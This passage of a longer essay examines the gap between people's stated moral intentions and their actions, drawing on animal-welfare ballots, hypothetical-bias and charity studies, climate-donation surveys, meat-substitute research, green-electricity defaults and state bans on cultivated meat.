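Campaign spending is another possible explanation. Oil companies spent more than $30 million against Washington's carbon fee in 2018, about twice what its supporters spent. Farm and meat interests also heavily outspent supporters of the bans in Denver and Sonoma County, whereas organized groups spent little against Proposition 12.

Campaign spending can't fully explain the results, though. In California in 2008, each side spent roughly $10 million, and the cage law won easily. In 2016, a carbon tax in Washington got only about 41% of the vote although its opponents had spent little. Spending also partly reflects how much a measure threatens an industry, because an industry facing closure has more reason to fight than one that can raise its prices. A measure's cost and the money spent against it therefore tend to rise together, and a dozen ballots are too few to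 separate their effects.

Political leanings only partly explain these votes. Vukina and colleagues review earlier research which found that support for cage laws in California and Massachusetts was strongest in areas that voted Democratic. But voters in Denver and Sonoma County, which are both heavily Democratic, rejected the closures.

Wording probably matters too, as it did in the slaughterhouse polls, but it is unlikely to have produced majorities of 63% on its own. The phrase "prevent cruelty" encourages a yes, while a question about prohibiting slaughterhouses leads voters to think about what else would disappear. But opponents have months during a ballot campaign to correct a flattering title, and California's opponents could quote a state forecast of higher prices.

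### If voters decide instead of shoppers

The gap suggests that, given abundance, people could treat animals better by making rules together than by each choosing what to buy. Carol decides on a law once instead of making a choice every week, so her habits don't get in the way. A law also protects her standing, because nobody at the barbecue can call her a prig for eating what everyone must eat. A concern worth $17 a year is too weak to change her shopping, but it can be enough to produce a majority if the law costs each voter little.

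Abundance should lower that cost in two ways. Paying an extra dollar for a dozen eggs matters less to richer people, and voters would worry less about losing a slaughterhouse if nobody needed a job there. Electorates with present incomes have already voted to abolish cages and the worst crowding, so a much richer electorate would probably do the same.

It is much less certain that voters would abolish slaughter. Under the cage laws, they could still buy eggs. No one has yet held a vote on ending slaughter where shops already sold cultivated meat as good and cheap as conventional meat, so the defeats in Denver and Switzerland are weak evidence of how such a vote would go. Majorities can also act against cultivated meat itself, and several American state legislatures have banned its sale.

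A vote protects only those whom the voters have in mind and whom their laws can reach. Proposition 2 applied to California's farmers but not to eggs from other states, and Woolley reports that production in California fell substantially while imports from states without such rules made up much of the shortfall. Proposition 12 closed that gap by also covering eggs brought in from other states. Voters in a rich country can protect hens abroad in the same way, by refusing eggs that don't meet their standards, but they have no similar power over animals raised abroad for other people to eat.

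## Promises compared with payments in charity and climate

People who give to charity or pay to offset their emissions each pay alone, whereas voters who banned cages knew that everyone else would pay for the ban too. But in charity and climate, researchers can compare a promise with a payment, both measured in money. If Carol says she would give $60 to a famine appeal and gives $20 when a collector rings the bell, her promise was three times her payment. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias, the amount by which people overstate what they would pay or give when no payment is due.

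### How far people overstate

The bias became a practical problem when governments wanted to put prices on things nobody sells. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, American officials wanted to know how much a clean coast was worth to the public, and they could find out only by asking people. Economists expected the answers to be too high, and one well-known recommendation was to halve them.

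List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. A few extreme results can strongly affect such an average. In a similar pool of 28 studies a few years later, the mean ratio of stated to real payment was 2.6, but the median was only 1.35. Five studies with ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8, for example, would have the same mean and median.

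The bias also depends on what people are paying for. List and Gallet found less bias for private goods, which only the buyer enjoys, than for public goods such as clean air. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* and found that people overstated what they would pay by only about 21%. Shoppers have bought products like shampoo before and know roughly what they are worth to them, and offering a high price for shampoo doesn't make them feel like better people.

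The largest of these reviews, by Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, covers 131 studies. Penn and Hu found that four techniques help to reduce the bias:

- A choice experiment asks people to pick among several options at different prices, instead of naming a sum.
- "Cheap talk" warns them, before they answer, that people tend to exaggerate.
- A consequentiality statement tells them that their answers may affect what happens.
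- A certainty question asks how sure they are, so that researchers can count a hesitant yes as a no.

These techniques give some idea of why people overstate what they would pay. If a warning or a question about certainty lowers their answers, some people must have said yes without thinking hard about the money. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better for public goods, and better still with a reminder of the person's budget and other things they could buy. People who only wanted to look generous would have less reason to change their answers after such a reminder. But a warning about exaggeration also makes a large promise look less impressive, so wanting to look generous may still play a part.

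The bias varies too much for a single number to correct every survey. *In surveys, people say* (2018) reports that Hu would like to build an app that estimates the bias from a study's design, its participants and the kind of good.

### Sparing a stranger pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge a £20 note each and the chance to spend it on a stranger. Each participant met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock and then made 20 decisions from another room. Paying nothing sent the stranger the strongest shock, paying part of a pound weakened it, and paying the full pound canceled it. At the end, participants could multiply whatever they had left by a random number up to ten, so someone who kept everything could go home with as much as £200. (The stranger was working with the researchers, who showed participants film of shocks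 they had given him earlier.)

Another 26 people only read a description and said what they would do. Only 7% of them said they would keep any of the money, and the average amount was £1.53. The people with real money all kept some of it, £12.52 on average. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 others to predict the result, and 74% thought participants would treat the stranger better when the shocks were real.

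The gap looks smaller if we compare what people promised to pay with what they paid. On average, the readers said they would give up £18.47 and the people with real notes gave up £7.48, so the promise was about 2.5 times the payment. Some of that difference may come from the question, which was whether readers would spend their £20 or keep it. The published figures are consistent with 24 readers giving up everything and two giving up nothing. The people with real notes could compromise by paying 40p to soften a shock, and some readers might have done the same if they had been able to.

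FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three further imaginary versions, and people said they would keep more money as the versions became more detailed. In the most detailed one, 15 people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and made all 20 decisions with imaginary money. They kept about as much as the people deciding with real money. The groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

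This result complicates the skeptical reading of the gap. People answering the most detailed version didn't have to sacrifice anything, yet they admitted that they would let a stranger suffer for money. The readers therefore seem to have given generous answers less because they wanted to look good than because they failed to imagine the temptation. If Carol pictured the price, the recipe and her children's faces before answering a pollster, her answer might be much closer to what she buys.

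That gives the optimist little comfort, because people who imagined the choice properly were more selfish. But the experiment deliberately set a stranger's pain against a large prize. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues at Ghent University tested a choice from which participants had nothing to gain. Participants believed that a machine was about to shock five mice and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. Among people who only imagined the choice, 66% said they would press the button, and among those who faced it, 84% did. Philosophers disagree about whether pressing is right, but people were no less willing to reduce the total harm when the choice was real.

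Even people's views of what is right can change when they are in the situation they are judging. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, people judged what a contestant in a small game show should do. The pattern of judgments reversed when people took part in the show instead of reading about it.

### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

Letting a coin decide is also a promise, since it commits a person to a result she may not like. For *In a very different voice* (1997), the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked 80 female students to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task gave a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull.

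When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. The researchers then suggested to another 20 that they could flip a coin. Ten did so in private, and nine of them took the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been about 1 in 93, so several students probably ignored the result or flipped again. In a third version, students could let the experimenter decide, and they were more willing to accept the decision when it gave them the better task.

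Batson thought the students wanted to appear moral without making a sacrifice. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) studied how people manage to appear moral to themselves. The students seemed to avoid comparing what they had done with their own standards, and there was little sign that they mistook an unfair flip for a fair one. When students faced a mirror, which tends to make people more aware of themselves, those who flipped took the better task only about half the time. Batson, Thompson and Chen later found no support for the idea that students cheated because they did not have the standard of fairness in mind.

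Other psychologists have suggested a kinder explanation, that the students may have flipped the coin hoping to win fairly and looked for an excuse only when they lost. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* counts somewhat against this. In its three studies, the 256 participants were willing to let a coin decide how to share money only if they could fudge the result. Someone hoping to win fairly would have had some reason to accept a coin flip that she could not fudge.

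FeldmanHall's readers failed to foresee a temptation, whereas Batson's students gave in to one they were already facing. The temptation was small, because being fair meant, at worst, doing a dull task. Making good behavior easy may therefore not be enough if people can evade it in private and gain something by doing so. A law against caged eggs removes that chance to evade.

### What people give to the distant poor

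Most people say that rich countries have duties to poor ones. In the Swedish survey behind *Perceptions and underpinnings of climate justice demands*, 76% to 80% of respondents agreed at least partly with statements supporting aid to poor countries. Far fewer supported more demanding ideas. 31% supported accepting climate refugees, and 14% would let poor countries skip emissions cuts for the sake of economic growth.

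Private gifts to the distant poor are tiny. *Giving USA 2025*, the standard annual estimate for the United States, puts gifts by individuals at about $392 billion in 2024, or 1.8% of disposable income, and that includes some enormous gifts by the very rich. About 6% of all American donations went to international causes. If individuals divided their gifts in the same way, the share of their income that went abroad was:

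1.8% × 6% ≈ 0.11%

That is 11 cents of every $100. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because churches also send money overseas. In the Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report 2025*, people in 101 countries reported giving an average of about 1% of their income to all causes, with a lower share in rich countries than in poor ones.

It is hard to tell from these figures how far people fall short of their promises, because people seldom say how much they think they should give. A Swede who agrees that her country should help may feel that she has done her part by paying taxes, since Sweden's government spent about 0.8% of national income on aid in 2024. Someone who says "we should help the poor" and gives $20 a year has not contradicted herself, because she never said how much help she meant.

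Studies that ask people about one particular gift and then watch what they do avoid this problem. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell University students about an upcoming daffodil sale for a cancer charity. 83% said they would buy at least one flower, and 43% did. In another of their experiments, students who imagined receiving $5 expected to give $2.44 to charity, while students who received the money gave $1.53. The predicted figure was about 1.9 times the actual one in the first experiment and 1.6 times in the second. Students predicted their classmates' behavior more accurately, expecting 56% to buy a daffodil, which suggests that they knew how people behave but made an exception for themselves.

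People also promise more from money they don't yet have. In five experiments with small lottery prizes, people who committed part of a prize to charity before the draw gave about a quarter more than people who decided after winning. The early commitments were binding, so hypothetical bias does not explain the difference. People may find it easier to give away money before it feels like their own, so someone who says what she would give from a fortune may give less once she has it.

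Large sums do not necessarily make people stingy, however. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each, with almost no conditions. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 given to charity. That 17% is a far larger share than people usually give of their incomes. But the recipients had not earned the money, and they knew that it came from someone else's generosity and that researchers would learn how they spent it.

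### One percent of income for the climate

The University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey* asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1% of their household income to fighting global warming. According to *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'* (Evans 2024), 69% said yes. Willingness was highest in hot, poor and vulnerable countries, but it averaged 62% in the richest fifth of countries. Across the whole survey, 86% thought that others in their country should try to fight global warming.

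Nobody who answered the survey had to pay. Christine Merk, an economist at the Kiel Institute for the World Economy who did not work on the survey, called the question very hypothetical. She also thought the high figures in Asia might reflect a stronger habit there of answering yes, Clean Energy Wire reports.

The same economists had already tested whether such answers correlate with real gifts. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed 8,000 American adults and asked each to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions. The full amount would have offset an average American's emissions for a year. In the first wave of 2,000 people, the average gift was $225. In that wave, 12% gave everything and 6% gave nothing.

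People's statements helped predict who would give more of the $450. Those who said they would contribute 1% of their income gave significantly more than those who said they would not, and those who reported avoiding flights gave about $75 more than those who did not.

The choices in Andre and colleagues' study are much weaker evidence of how much people would give from their own earnings. The researchers paid out the choices of only 25 participants, drawn at random, so promising $225 cost a participant less than $3 on average. They also acknowledge that people may be freer with money a researcher has just given them. Both features matter less for comparing groups of people, which was the researchers' main interest.

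Data on actual donations suggest a much larger gap between promises and payments. If half of Americans, with average incomes, gave 1% of their disposable income to fight climate change, they would give about $110 billion a year. *Giving USA 2025* estimates that all American charities for the environment and animals received about $22 billion in 2024, and only part of that was for the climate. On these rough assumptions, Americans promise at least five times what they give.

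But Americans are not actually charged 1% of their income. Many may have imagined a tax that everyone would pay, and would contribute if it existed. In the Swedish survey, 78% felt obliged to reduce their emissions if other people did the same, compared with 63% who felt morally responsible to act on climate change. However, climate ballots have had mixed results, so not everyone who likes the idea of a shared sacrifice votes for one.

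Andre and colleagues found that people also underestimate one another. On average, participants guessed that other Americans gave $128, when the real average was $225. Gifts rose by $12 when participants were told that 62% of Americans say they try to fight global warming, and by $16 when they were told that 79% think people should try. These increases of 5% or 6% are small, but they mean some people were holding back because they thought they would be almost alone.

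Short interventions can change what people say about climate change without getting them to do more about it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, researchers in 63 countries measured people's belief in climate change, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share information about it. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, picking out numbers on a screen, with one tree planted for each completed page. Average belief was 86% and average policy support was 72%. The researchers tested 11 short interventions, such as writing a letter to a child in the future. Some slightly raised belief, support or willingness to share, but none got people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer.

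### Concern and measured emissions

A carbon offset lets people pay to cancel their emissions without changing how they live. If two-thirds of people would really give up 1% of their income for the climate, many of them should be willing to add a few euros to the price of a flight. In a 2022 analysis of more than 63,000 bookings with a Swiss airline, Sebastian Berger and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of bookings included an offset. Across all bookings, passengers were willing to pay an average of about €1 per ton of carbon dioxide. The Americans who divided $450 gave the equivalent of about $14 for each ton that an average American emits, but a researcher had provided the money.

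Refusing an offset can also be a sign of distrust or inattention. Many offset projects have cut emissions by much less than they claimed, and a passenger who knows this may reasonably decline to buy one. In the field experiment reported in *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, customers of a delivery service bought more offsets when the price fell, but did not buy more when each offset canceled more carbon. Taken literally, these choices imply that the customers placed no value on the carbon. After the company made the extra carbon savings more prominent, their choices implied a value of about €16 per ton.

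Offsets are a small part of what people do about the climate, so other researchers have compared people's environmental concern with their total emissions. Stephanie Moser and Silke Kleinhückelkotten (2018) surveyed about 1,000 Germans. People who saw themselves as environmentally minded did more of the things they considered green, but this did little to reduce their overall energy use and carbon footprint, which depended more on income. Heidi Bruderer Enzler and Andreas Diekmann (2019) found a similarly weak link between environmental concern and lower emissions in Switzerland.

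Both pairs of researchers estimated emissions from what people said about their homes, cars, flights and other habits, so the figures are rough. They are still better evidence than a count of green acts, which can give carrying a cloth bag the same weight as giving up a flight to Thailand.

The link between concern about the climate and emissions can be weak even when the concern is sincere, for at least two reasons. First, people are often wrong about which acts matter, so a sincere person may recycle carefully but heat a large house. Second, much of a person's footprint depends on decisions she made years earlier, such as where to live, or that others made for her, such as how a power company generates electricity. If the company makes green electricity the default, her emissions can fall without any change in her concern.

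### When intentions predict actions

In psychological studies of many other areas of life, people's stated intentions predict their behavior fairly well. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they did. That is a strong correlation for psychology, though intentions accounted for only 28% of the variation in behavior.

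Sheeran also looked at studies of health behavior, such as exercise and cancer screening, to see who was failing to follow through. Of the people who intended to act, about 53% did. Of those who did not intend to, about 7% acted anyway. A "no" was therefore much more reliable than a "yes". If 60% of a group intend to act, the share who do so is about:

(0.60 × 0.53) + (0.40 × 0.07) ≈ 35%

A correlation can't show that intentions cause actions, because something else, such as habit, might produce both. Thomas Webb and Sheeran addressed this in 2006 by pooling 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36. So intentions do affect behavior, but behavior changes only about half as much as intentions do.

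These findings concern what people plan to do, which is narrower than what they think is right. Someone who intends to have a test on Tuesday has already weighed the trouble it will cause her, but she can agree that people should fight global warming without deciding to do anything. Statements also predict behavior best when they refer to one particular act in the near future, and when the act is easy. That helps explain why opinions about Reagan and Mondale predicted votes so well in the 1984 election survey, and why concern for the environment predicts total emissions so poorly.

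### How much to discount a moral promise

The table sets the promises in these studies beside the payments.

| What people said they would do | What people did | Promise divided by payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a certain price for a consumer good | Paid somewhat less | About 1.2 |
| Give $2.44 of $5 to charity | Gave $1.53 | 1.6 |
| Buy a daffodil for charity (83%) | Bought one (43%) | 1.9 |
| Look after their health as they intended | About 53% of them did | 1.9 |
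| Give up £18.47 to spare a stranger shocks | Gave up £7.48 | 2.5 |
| Pay for various goods, in List and Gallet's experiments | Paid much less on average | About 3 |
| Give 1% of income for the climate (assuming half of Americans) | Gave far less | At least 5 |

For a single, definite request, a reasonable rule is to expect people to deliver between a third and two-thirds of what they promise. The rule is rough because some rows compare sums of money while others compare numbers of people, and some compare two separate groups while others follow the same people.

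The discount seems to grow with the sacrifice, from a flower to a yearly share of income. But the larger promises in the table are also vaguer, and nobody asked the people who made them to pay. To isolate the effect of the amount, researchers would have to ask people how they would respond to requests for small and large gifts, and then actually make both requests.

Evidence from real gifts suggests that the amount of money available matters less on its own than one might think. In 2019, Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay pooled experiments in which people could share money with a stranger, and found that the share they gave fell only slightly as the amount grew. The people who received $10,000 still gave $1,700 to charity. It seems to matter more whether people think of the money as their own, whether someone asks them for it, and whether they can refuse without anyone, including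 themselves, noticing.

Greater wealth would change some of these conditions more than others. A $60 gift would become trivial for Carol, but she would soon think of the extra income as her own, as most people do with a raise. And unless a law required her to give the money or a collector asked for it, she could keep intending to give it without doing so.

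## What people do when acting well becomes cheaper

A shop can cut the price of a meat substitute, and a power company can supply green electricity to every customer who doesn't opt out. Either change makes it easier to act well while leaving people's values about the same. How people respond is therefore better evidence than a poll would be of how much price or effort had been stopping them.

### The low-cost hypothesis

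According to the low-cost hypothesis, concern for the environment affects what people do mainly when acting on it is cheap and convenient. Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003), in *Green and Greenback*, found support for this in a random sample of 2,307 Germans. If they are right, a keen environmentalist would be more likely than her indifferent neighbor to sort her glass for recycling, but both would still drive to work.

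In *Experimental evidence of an environmental attitude-behavior gap in high-cost situations*, Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2019) gave Americans real money to keep or to invest in preventing carbon emissions, at a substantial risk of losing it. According to Linnaeus University's account, participants generally invested when the stakes were low and kept the money when the stakes were high. Their environmental attitudes made a difference only at low stakes. Farjam and colleagues conclude that raising environmental concern can achieve only so much by itself. They suspect that concerned people take cheap actions to relieve the discomfort of not living up to their beliefs, and avoid the expensive ones that would do more good.

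Other researchers have found that concern matters about as much for difficult acts as for easy ones. *The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior*, a natural experiment on household recycling, found that people's attitudes and the difficulty of recycling had separate effects that added together. Taube and colleagues (2023), in *Applying the Campbell Paradigm to Travel Behavior*, reached the same conclusion in three studies of how people travel, with 529, 382 and 176 participants.

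The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose one neighbor has an attitude of −1 and another has an attitude of +1, and that the Campbell formula, in which attitude minus difficulty gives the logarithm of the odds, describes them both:

| Difficulty of the act | Less concerned neighbor | More concerned neighbor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 points |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
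| −4 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

The formula gives concern the same weight in every row. But hardly anyone does the difficult act, so a researcher who compared its percentages with those for the moderate act would conclude that concern matters mainly when acting is easy. Concern also makes little difference to the percentages when an act is almost effortless, because nearly everyone does it.

Under abundance, Carol's concern for chickens could matter more than it does now, or it could stop mattering because people who care nothing for chickens would buy the substitute too. Which happens depends on how much easier it becomes to act well, and a lower price may not make it much easier.

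### The price of giving

Charity is a good place to study the effect of price alone, because money is almost all that a donor gives up. The price of giving is what it costs a donor to get one more dollar to the recipient. James Andreoni and John Miller varied this price in an experiment published in 2002, in which 176 students divided tokens between themselves and a stranger. In some rounds a token was worth three times as much to the recipient as to the giver, and in others it was worth a third as much.

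Nearly all the students chose consistently enough for an economist to fit a stable ranking to their choices, but the rankings differed. About 47% of the students were selfish or close to it. Another 30% roughly equalized the two payoffs, and 22% mostly gave the tokens to whoever would get more out of them. Here is what a pure example of each would do with 40 tokens:

| | A token is worth 1 if kept, 3 if given | A token is worth 3 if kept, 1 if given |
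|---|---|---|
| Selfish student | Gives 0 | Gives 0 |
| Student who equalizes | Gives 10, so each gets 30 | Gives 30, so each gets 30 |
| Student who maximizes the total | Gives all 40, so the recipient gets 120 | Gives 0 |

When giving becomes cheap enough, the student who maximizes the total payoff switches from keeping every token to giving every token away, while the selfish student still keeps everything. The student who wants equality gives up fewer tokens when giving is cheap, because fewer are enough to equalize the payoffs. So cheaper giving does not always lead people who care about others to sacrifice more.

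In a 2007 study, Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to about 50,000 people who had previously given to a political charity in the United States. Some letters promised that another donor would match each gift, at a rate of one, two or three dollars for every dollar given. With a three-to-one match, a recipient could get a dollar to the charity by giving only 25 cents.

Offering a match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the money given per letter by 19%. But larger matches did no better than the one-to-one match. If donors had weighed the good they did against its cost, a price of 25 cents for each dollar the charity received should have attracted more gifts than a price of 50 cents. Similarly, a delivery service's customers didn't buy more carbon offsets when each offset canceled more carbon.

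The match may have worked as an endorsement. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul wrote to opera-goers in Munich for a children's charity. They told some recipients that a donor had already made a large gift, and told others that this donor would match what they gave. People gave more of their own money when they heard only about the large gift.

Nearly 98% of the people Karlan and List wrote to gave nothing in reply, whatever the price. All of them had supported the charity before, so they can't all have been indifferent to it. A letter is easy to throw away, and many of them probably never thought about the offer.

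A match also differs from abundance because it makes $20 do more good without making it any easier to part with. The experiments therefore show that most people respond weakly to how much good their money does, but they don't show how people would respond to having more money.

### Meat substitutes at the same price

A meat substitute reaches price parity when it costs no more than the meat it replaces. Researchers have mostly had to treat this as a hypothetical, because plant-based meat usually costs more and shops don't yet sell cultivated meat in quantity.

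In *Consumer preferences for farm-raised meat, lab-grown meat, and plant-based meat alternatives* (2020), Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk asked more than 1,800 Americans to make a series of imaginary purchases. Each time, people could choose a beef burger, a cultivated one, either of two plant-based ones, or nothing, at prices from $2.99 to $10.49 a pound. The researchers estimated that if all four burgers cost the same, 72% of those buying one would choose beef, 16% a burger made with pea protein, 7% one containing a protein that imitates an animal's, and 5% the cultivated burger. In an earlier Canadian study, where every burger cost $4, a slightly larger share chose a substitute, with 65% choosing beef, 21% a plant-based burger and 11% a cultivated one.

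These shares are far below what people claim when asked a more general question. In the Sentience Institute's 2017 survey, more than half said they would prefer substitutes that cost the same as meat. About half as many picked any substitute at the imaginary meat counter. The products may explain some of the difference, since survey respondents were asked to assume that the substitutes closely resembled meat, while the shoppers had to guess what a lab-grown burger would be like.

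Beef kept its majority share even when Van Loo and colleagues halved the price of the substitutes. Someone who turns down a substitute at half price has a reason other than price. Information about the environment and about how companies make the products changed the shares only slightly. When the burgers carried brand names, beef's share rose to 80%.

Nobody in these studies had to pay for the food or eat it. Shops' sales records avoid that problem, and economists use them to estimate cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in sales of one product when the price of another rises by 1%. Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (2023), a review by Jacob Peacock, describes two such studies of American grocery stores. Their results differ even in the direction of the effect. By one study's estimates, a 10% cut in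 the price of plant-based meat would reduce chicken sales by 0.08% and slightly increase beef sales. By the other's, it would reduce pork sales by 1.1% and increase chicken sales by 0.4%.

Rethink Priorities takes these small numbers as a reason to doubt that cheaper plant-based meat would displace much animal meat. But they would be small in any case, because plant-based meat makes up only about 1% of the meat Americans buy. Suppose a 10% price cut raised sales of plant-based meat by 15%, and every extra pack replaced a pack of animal meat. Sales of animal meat would then fall by:

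(15% × 1) / 99 ≈ 0.15%

So we would see an elasticity close to zero even if shoppers treated the two products as perfect replacements. The conflicting signs are a bigger problem for the optimist. In the 2026 version of his review, Peacock adds that studies of imitation butter and milk are just as inconsistent, and that some suggest people buy more of the animal product when the imitation gets cheaper.

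### Taste, labels and habit

If Carol turns down a plant-based burger that costs the same as a meat one, it may be because she expects it to taste worse, and until recently she would usually have been right. In blind tests run by the nonprofit NECTAR, more than 2,600 American meat eaters compared 122 plant-based products, in 14 categories, with the meat they imitate (FoodNavigator-USA, 2025). Food companies run such tests too but rarely publish the results, according to Grist.

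According to a summary of NECTAR's *Taste of the Industry 2025* (2025), a plant-based product won an award if at least half the tasters rated it the same as the meat or better. Of the 122 products, 20 won. A product could meet this standard and still taste worse than meat, because if two burgers were identical, well over half the tasters would either notice no difference or happen to prefer the imitation. So most plant-based meat still fails an easy taste test. American shops' revenue from it fell 7% from 2023 to 2024, but falling sales don't yet show that people would reject a perfect copy.

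Dairy substitutes are closer to the original. In 2026 NECTAR gave 2,183 people 98 dairy-free products as they would normally have them, with creamer in coffee and cream cheese on a bagel, Protein Production Technology reports. Twenty-seven of the products won awards, and an oat drink made for coffee did as well as whole milk, according to NECTAR's *Taste of the Industry 2026* (2026). Most of the other products still need improvement.

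Shoppers know what they are buying, however, and a label can change how food tastes. Rethink Priorities reviews four small experiments that compared blind tastings with informed ones. In one, 175 Americans ranked four burgers. The Beyond Burger fell from third to last when people knew what it was, but the Impossible Burger, also plant-based, came first both times, ahead of beef. In another, 102 French people liked a plant-based sausage somewhat better after seeing its packaging, though they still strongly preferred pork.

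People who tasted the Impossible Burger liked it better than beef even when they knew what it was, so labels don't always make a substitute less appealing. Yet only 7% of Van Loo and colleagues' shoppers would have picked a burger of its kind at the same price. The studies used different people at different times, but the contrast suggests that many people refuse substitutes because of what they expect or are used to, and would like some of them if they tried them.

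Cafeterias are useful here because customers eat what they choose and come back the next day. Emma Garnett and her colleagues analyzed more than 94,000 meals sold in cafeterias at the University of Cambridge. In an experiment at one of them, increasing the number of vegetarian dishes from one to two out of four raised the vegetarian share of sales by 7.8 percentage points, from about 19% to 27%. In a later study, the cafeteria made vegetarian meals 20p cheaper and meat meals 20p more expensive, and the vegetarian share rose by only about 3 points. Nobody had changed diners' views about animals in either study. Many seem to have chosen whatever looked best that day, and a second vegetarian dish gave them another chance to find one they liked.

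Most of them still ate meat, though, as did most diners when a dining hall at the University of California, Los Angeles, added Impossible meat to its menu in a trial that Hannah Malan and colleagues published in 2022. Peacock treats that trial as one of the few real tests of a substitute that was competitive on price, taste and convenience at once. He concludes that most consumers today would keep eating mainly animal meat even if substitutes matched it on all three, because social and psychological factors, such as the belief that meat is natural, also shape what people eat.

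Peacock's critics answer that hardly anyone in the field expects parity to be enough, and that it is a condition substitutes must meet before anything else can work. His conclusion is also about present consumers, who have eaten meat all their lives. It is a weaker guide to how their grandchildren would behave, because they would form their habits with both products available.

The evidence allows only a rough estimate for Carol's town. If cultivated chicken reached the shops tomorrow and matched farmed chicken in price and taste, about a quarter of purchases might switch fairly soon. The rest would depend on whether people tried it and what their neighbors thought of it.

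### When the better choice is the default

Acting well can also take effort, and a default removes nearly all of it. In an experiment published in 2015, Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz worked with a German electricity supplier to vary how its website offered green electricity to about 42,000 households. Green electricity cost slightly more than the ordinary kind. Among visitors who signed a contract, 7.2% chose it when they had to tick a box to get it, and 69.1% kept it when the box was already ticked.

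Did those 69% want green electricity? Because chance decided who saw which page, we can combine the two results:

- About 7% wanted green electricity enough to tick a box for it.
- About 31% wanted to avoid it enough to untick the box.
- The remaining 62% would have taken whichever kind the supplier had chosen for them.

Employees who stay in a pension plan their company picked behave in much the same way, and they have no moral reason to stay. So accepting a green default is not by itself evidence of concern for the climate. Among the people who did act, more than four times as many acted to save a little money as to help the climate, which favors the skeptical reading.

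But the 62% are also a problem for the skeptic. If their choices revealed their values, they would have to value ordinary electricity on one version of the page and green electricity on the other. More plausibly, they cared slightly about both the money and the climate, but not enough about either to look into the choice. Some may also have taken the ticked box as advice from a company that knew more than they did.

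In 2021, Ulf Liebe, Jennifer Gewinner and Andreas Diekmann studied records from Swiss suppliers that had moved more than 200,000 households, and thousands of businesses, to green electricity unless they objected. Around 80% of customers kept it, and most were still paying the higher price years later. Inattention alone is a less convincing explanation of why businesses stayed than of why households did, because businesses have accountants to look at their bills.

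Defaults can change what people eat, too. Pelle Guldborg Hansen and colleagues varied the default lunch on registration forms for conferences in Denmark. At one conference, 2% of guests asked for a vegetarian lunch when the default contained meat. When the default was vegetarian and guests could ask for meat, 87% kept the vegetarian lunch. Eating one vegetarian lunch among colleagues is much easier than giving up meat at home, and some guests may have eaten more meat at dinner to compensate. Still, few of those who kept the vegetarian lunch can have felt that a meal without meat was a serious loss.

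### Laws against cultivated meat

Governments can also take away options that would make acting well easier. WLRN's *Appeals court upholds Florida's ban on lab-grown meat* (2026) lists seven states that have banned cultivated meat: Florida and Alabama in 2024, then Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas (for two years) in 2025. South Dakota has since imposed a moratorium from July 2026 to June 2031, with up to 30 days in jail for violations, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*. The governor had vetoed a permanent ban a few months earlier, saying that he wouldn't eat cultivated meat himself but that banning a lawful product went against South Dakota's values.

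In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban on cultivated meat, a substitute for meat from slaughtered animals. Upside Foods, which makes cultivated chicken, had challenged the law. Mondaq's *Lab-Grown Meat Meets The Supremacy Clause* explains that the judges relied partly on earlier rulings that let states ban horsemeat.

The bans are weak evidence that people in these states want animals to go on dying for food. Legislators, not voters, passed all of them, and the politicians responsible have mostly defended them on other grounds. Florida's agriculture commissioner, who owns a farm, spoke of protecting farmers and said that nobody had proved the product safe. Governor Ron DeSantis presented the law as a defense against a "global elite". FOX 7 Austin's *Challenge to Texas lab-grown meat ban can move forward, federal judge says* (2026) reports that Texas's agriculture commissioner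 complained of meat "marketed by billionaires". These arguments appeal to loyalty and suspicion, and someone who felt sorry for chickens could agree with all of them.

Lobbying partly explains the bans. In Florida and Alabama, the leaders of the state cattlemen's associations stood beside the governors as they signed, according to Fortune (2024). But the national cattlemen's association opposed outright bans, as did the Meat Institute, whose members include large companies such as JBS that are developing cultivated meat themselves. Some ranchers have also spoken out against the bans, as Scott-Reid (2025) describes in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading, but Some Ranchers Are Speaking Out*. The industry was therefore divided. Pressure from local producers and distrust of the technology and its promoters together seem to explain the bans better than either does alone.

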